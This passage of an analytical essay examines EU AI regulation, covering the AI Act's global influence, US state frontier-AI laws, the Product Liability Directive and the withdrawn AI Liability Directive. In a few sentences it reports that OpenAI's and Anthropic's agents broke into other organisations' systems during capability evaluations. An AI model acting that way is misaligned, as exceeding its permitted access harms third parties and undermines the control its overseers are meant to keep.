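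Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such tests. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's "development", and the guidelines apply that duty throughout the model's life. The Commission's case looks good for any model that was already on sale and weaker for one that was not.

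The incidents support Wachter's complaint in one way, since officials asked questions after the break-ins had happened. They also complicate her remedy, because the evaluations themselves caused the harm, and an outside auditor who tests for the same abilities will need equally secure containment.

### Has the Act become a model for other countries?

Both companies are American, and so are most of the others that these rules affect. Wachter says the Act's global effect "cannot be overstated", but she explains why in only about a paragraph. Article 2 covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, and few will want to give up a market of 448 million people. She also expects a "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules abroad. Companies may apply the strictest rules everywhere because one standard is simpler, and other governments may copy the EU's rules,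 as many did with its data protection law, the GDPR.

The evidence on companies is mixed. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 did not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that process images. The guidelines make that choice easier, because a provider that explicitly excludes the EU market can avoid responsibility for a model that others build into products. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the Code, but both had published their own safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was final, so the Code made them answerable to a regulator for something they were already doing.

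California and New York have passed laws that resemble the EU's rules for the most capable models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires published frameworks, allows 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the news site The Paypers.

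The resemblance is weak evidence that these laws imitate the EU Act, and their details suggest American origins. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It takes that number, and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which came about six weeks before the EU's political agreement. California's legislature had already used both in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's governor named California as the model when signing the RAISE Act. Neither state law contains anything like the EU Act's list of high-risk uses.

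Illinois has gone furthest towards Wachter's remedy. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. The requirement more likely comes from SB 1047, which had proposed yearly audits for AI developers, than from the Digital Services Act, which requires them for large platforms. It can't have come from the AI Act, which has no such requirement. Illinois may therefore carry out Wachter's proposal before the EU adopts it.

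South Korea is a better example of a country imitating the EU. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places duties on "high-impact" AI in listed areas such as hiring, lending and healthcare. It also requires labels on AI-generated content and makes some foreign companies appoint a local representative. These rules closely follow the structure of the EU's law. But Korea left out the EU's bans, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so companies risk much less by breaking the Korean law.

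The American federal government has pushed in the other direction. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and criticised the EU's digital rules. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Americans who support measures similar to the EU's tend not to mention Europe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, remarked that much of this was already law in Europe and that Amodei did not say so. Such omissions do not rule out some European influence, since an American politician who borrowed from Brussels would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

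## Liability for harm caused by AI

The Commission can fine the provider of a dangerous model, but none of the money goes to the people the model harmed. They have to claim compensation under liability law, which Wachter examines through the two directives the EU was preparing in 2024. Only the Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), became law. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their national laws into line with it. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs older ones.

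If a country misses the deadline, its residents can't rely directly on the directive against a manufacturer, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. They would have to use existing national law, which the courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can, or sue the state for being late. With a few exceptions, countries may not make the rules stricter or more lenient.

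### What counts as damage

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data and damage to property, unless the property is used only for professional purposes. Wachter writes that the same exception applies to data, but the adopted text excludes any data used for professional purposes, even if people also use it privately.

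Financial and immaterial losses count only when they result from damage on this list. A patient injured by a surgical robot can claim lost wages, and pain and suffering if national law allows it, but a worker who loses a job because of a faulty algorithm can claim nothing. The directive's preamble states that purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination should not by themselves trigger liability. Wachter is therefore correct in her first objection, that the directive leaves out these harms.

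Some of the most serious complaints about chatbots, however, do concern harms the new directive covers, which include death and psychological injury. Renew Europe's *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026) describes a seminar in the European Parliament with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Garcia believes that his conversations with Character.AI chatbots contributed to his death. The directive tells courts to consider the needs of a product's intended users and the foreseeable behaviour of groups such as children. But its preamble also says that information is not a product. A company could therefore argue that the chatbot's words caused the harm, not the software, and courts will have to decide whether that distinction makes sense for a program designed to produce words.

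### Strict liability and the burden of proof

Wachter writes that the directive only appears to create strict liability, because claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. Lawyers, however, use the term to mean that claimants need not prove fault (careless or otherwise wrongful conduct by the manufacturer).

Suppose an app that calculates insulin doses recommends ten times the right amount, and the user ends up in hospital. In a fault-based claim, the user would have to show what the developers did wrong, such as skipping a test. Under the directive, it is enough that the app was less safe than the public can expect and that this caused the injury, however careful the developers were. The manufacturer also remains liable if it designed a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, or if a later update under its control introduced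 the defect.

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, a defence that partly reintroduces the question of fault. This could matter for machine learning, where failures are hard to predict, but it should not help the maker of the insulin app, since ordinary testing would find such an error. Countries that already deny manufacturers this defence may continue to do so, and others may remove it for specific kinds of product.

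Wachter's second objection is that the burden of proof is "almost insurmountable" for people without expertise or a lawyer. The directive offers several forms of help. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has. Wachter worries that the documents will be too technical to use, but Article 9(6) lets the court demand them in an easily understandable form if the cost is proportionate. Article 10 then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

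- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. Wachter finds these conditions nearly as hard to meet as the ordinary burden of proof. The rule on safety requirements will be less useful at first because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

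She does not discuss Article 10(4), which was written for such cases. It applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulties after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity. The claimant then need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court must presume it. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Claimants must argue that the difficulty exists, but they need not prove it or explain how the AI system works. The app's user could present the recommended dose and the hospital records, and the company would have to disprove the connection.

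This answers much of the second objection for physical harm. Claimants may still need to pay for an expert, and courts in 27 countries may disagree about what "likely" means. But judges were already easing the burden of proof under the old law. In a 2015 ruling described by Mondaq, the EU's Court of Justice held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. In a 2017 vaccine case, the court let national judges infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling could help users of AI, since copies of the same software version are normally identical.

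### How much claimants receive

Easing the burden of proof may not lead to many claims. Wachter cites the Commission's 2022 impact assessment, which estimated that there were between 209 and 452 product liability cases a year across the EU. Compensation ranged from €20,000 to €1.5 million for deaths, from €1,500 to €700,000 for injuries and from €5,000 to €25,000 for property damage. She writes that claimants in the United States can recover millions of dollars.

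If each of the 452 cases had ended in a single payment at the top of the range for a death, all manufacturers selling in the EU would together have paid about €680 million. That supports Wachter's fear that companies will treat damages as a cost of doing business. However, the figures don't show how many victims settled out of court, and they cover all kinds of products, not just AI.

The new directive removes two financial limits from the 1985 directive. One excluded property damage below €500. The other let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective items. Wachter says this cap could not exceed €70 million, but the 1985 directive made €70 million the lowest cap a country could choose. Few claims can have come near that amount, so she is probably right that removing the cap will not raise ordinary awards much.

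### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

The second directive dealt with fault-based claims under national law, which can cover kinds of damage that product liability does not. It was meant to make evidence easier to obtain without changing each country's definition of fault. A claimant would have had to prove that the provider or deployer was at fault and that the AI system's output caused the damage. The court could then have presumed that the fault caused the output. For example, if a provider had neglected to check its training data, the claimant would not have had to prove that this neglect caused the system's biased score.

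Wachter objects that proving fault would still have been very hard. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence only for high-risk systems, which leaves out most chatbots, recommender systems and pricing algorithms. For those systems, the court would have presumed a causal link only if it was excessively difficult to prove. The AI Act also sets few duties for them, so a claimant would have had to find another law the company had broken.

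She also criticises the proposal for excluding cases where a person made the final decision, because a company could avoid liability by adding a token human. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) agrees that this weakened the proposal but suggests that the courts could have limited the damage. In the 2023 *Schufa* case, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a recruiter who follows a computer's ranking has not really made an independent assessment.

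### A rejected applicant

Suppose the ranking tool discussed earlier gives women lower scores. A recruiter at a private company relies on the scores and rejects a woman the company would otherwise have interviewed.

A job applicant who is denied an interview after an AI tool discriminates against her and gives her a low score has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because she has no injury, damaged property or lost data. The AI Liability Directive might have helped her. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim it would have made simpler. Because the tool is high-risk, a court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about it, even before she sued. But the company would have pointed to the recruiter's role, and she would still have had to prove that she lost the interview because of the low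 score.

Non-discrimination law offers a woman rejected by an AI hiring tool more than either liability directive does. EU rules on equal treatment at work bind private employers, and she does not have to prove intent or fault. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, such as figures showing that the tool shortlists far fewer women, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. Compensation must be effective and dissuasive, but EU countries may limit it for applicants who would not have got the job anyway, as Germany does at three months' pay.

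A rejected job applicant has difficulty getting the figures from the employer. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that rejected applicants have no right to see the employer's recruitment records, although a court may count a refusal to disclose them against the employer.

Data protection law can help with that. Under the GDPR she can ask how an automated decision used her data, and she can cite *Schufa* to argue that the ranking was such a decision. She can also claim compensation for immaterial harm, such as distress, if she proves that a breach of the GDPR caused it. The sums can be very small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 might be enough for users who had lost control of their Facebook data.

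Articles 85 and 86 of the AI Act give people rights to complain and to demand an explanation, but not to compensation. If a job applicant demands an explanation, the employer must describe the AI tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, the right to an explanation applies even if a recruiter made the final choice. The explanation could give the applicant the facts she needs for a discrimination claim, but until the Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, the employer may not have the information to explain the decision well.

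Opponents of the AI Liability Directive cited this kind of overlap to argue that the EU did not need it. According to Agence Europe, a Liberal member of the Parliament said that many stakeholders knew of no case that existing law would not cover. The Product Liability Directive expressly leaves other claims intact, so the harms Wachter lists as excluded from it may still have a remedy under other laws. According to an article on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025), national courts will have to reach results close to those of the withdrawn directive anyway, because the principle of effectiveness prohibits national procedure from making EU rights excessively difficult to use.

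That principle helps only people who have an EU right to enforce. Equal treatment law protects people on grounds such as sex, ethnicity, age and disability, but an algorithm can also disadvantage people who use a certain web browser or live on a certain street. A person who is refused a loan because of a software error may have no claim unless the error also breaches data protection law. A job applicant can sue the employer for discrimination, but generally not the company that built the tool, and she must first suspect that discrimination occurred. All of these laws leave a gap in cases like Wachter's example of people who never see a job advertisement because software did not show it to them.

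### The withdrawal and the attempt to revive the directive

The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* dates the formal notice of withdrawal to 6 October 2025.

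The Parliament's lead negotiator, the German conservative Axel Voss, called the plan a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Some soon suspected US influence, because the announcement came just as Vice President Vance was criticising EU regulation in Paris. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that the Social Democrat Tiemo Wölken sued the Commission for documents that might show whether Vance's meeting with its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had played a part.

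The proposal was in trouble well before that meeting. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that work stopped until the AI Act was complete and that the Council had held only preliminary discussions. In May 2025 the Parliament's consumer protection committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Industry opposed it too, and Coulter quotes the technology trade association CCIA Europe welcoming the withdrawal. The lack of support among governments is enough to explain the decision, though American pressure may have affected the timing.

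Still, "no foreseeable agreement" was a prediction, since Voss had not yet published a draft report and the full Parliament was not due to vote until February 2026. The Polish government, which held the Council presidency, wanted to continue. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave another reason for withdrawing the directive: countries would have applied it in different ways. This is a weak argument for having no common rules, because claims now depend on 27 national laws that differ even more. It better supports a regulation, and the Parliament's research service had recommended one covering all software in September 2024.

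In December 2025 the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules in a debate on 22 October 2026. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook, and that the Greens and Socialists calling for more regulation were living on "a completely different planet".

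The Commission also defended the withdrawal. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, quotes Commissioner Jozef Síkela blaming "a big reluctance by the Council" and pointing to the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. Neither would compensate the companies that the agents broke into. The AI Act provides for fines. Only natural persons can claim under the Product Liability Directive, and it does not apply to a product that has never gone on the market or into service. The companies would have to rely on national law.

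### Would Wachter's reforms work?

Wachter proposes liability without fault, which the Product Liability Directive already provides for the damage it covers. A stronger reform would also remove the need to prove a defect. The Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI in 2020, and Inside Privacy reports that a study for the Parliament again recommended strict liability for high-risk systems in July 2025. This could work for a delivery robot that knocks someone down, because the injury is a harm regardless of who was to blame. It would not work for a hiring tool, because if 100 people apply for one job, 99 lose out and most of them have suffered no wrong. The law needs some test of unfair treatment, so an applicant would still have to prove more than the rejection itself.

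She also suggests a full reversal of the burden of proof. For physical injuries this would add little to Article 10(4), and it would let anyone who fell ill while using a health app make the developer prove the app was safe. The legislators deliberately chose not to go that far. A presumption like Article 10(4)'s would be more useful in national fault-based claims, where the withdrawal left claimants with no new help.

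Widening the definition of harm is harder than Wachter suggests, because the Product Liability Directive defines a defect as a lack of safety. A tool that ranks women lower than men is unfair, but it is not unsafe in the ordinary sense. Lawmakers would have to specify how fair a product must be, as well as add discrimination to the list of damage. The AI Act's rules on bias are weak because they lack the same threshold. It would be simpler to let victims of discrimination sue the maker of a tool under equality law.

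Wachter's case for recalls, compulsory redesign, audits and temporary bans is stronger. Compensating one job applicant does not correct the scores of later applicants, and some harms, such as misinformation, have no single victim to compensate. Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can already order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Consumer organisations can also ask a court to stop infringements of the Act that harm consumers, without waiting for each victim to sue. Job applicants probably do not count as consumers, so extending that right to trade unions and equality bodies would be a modest way to give them the remedy she wants.
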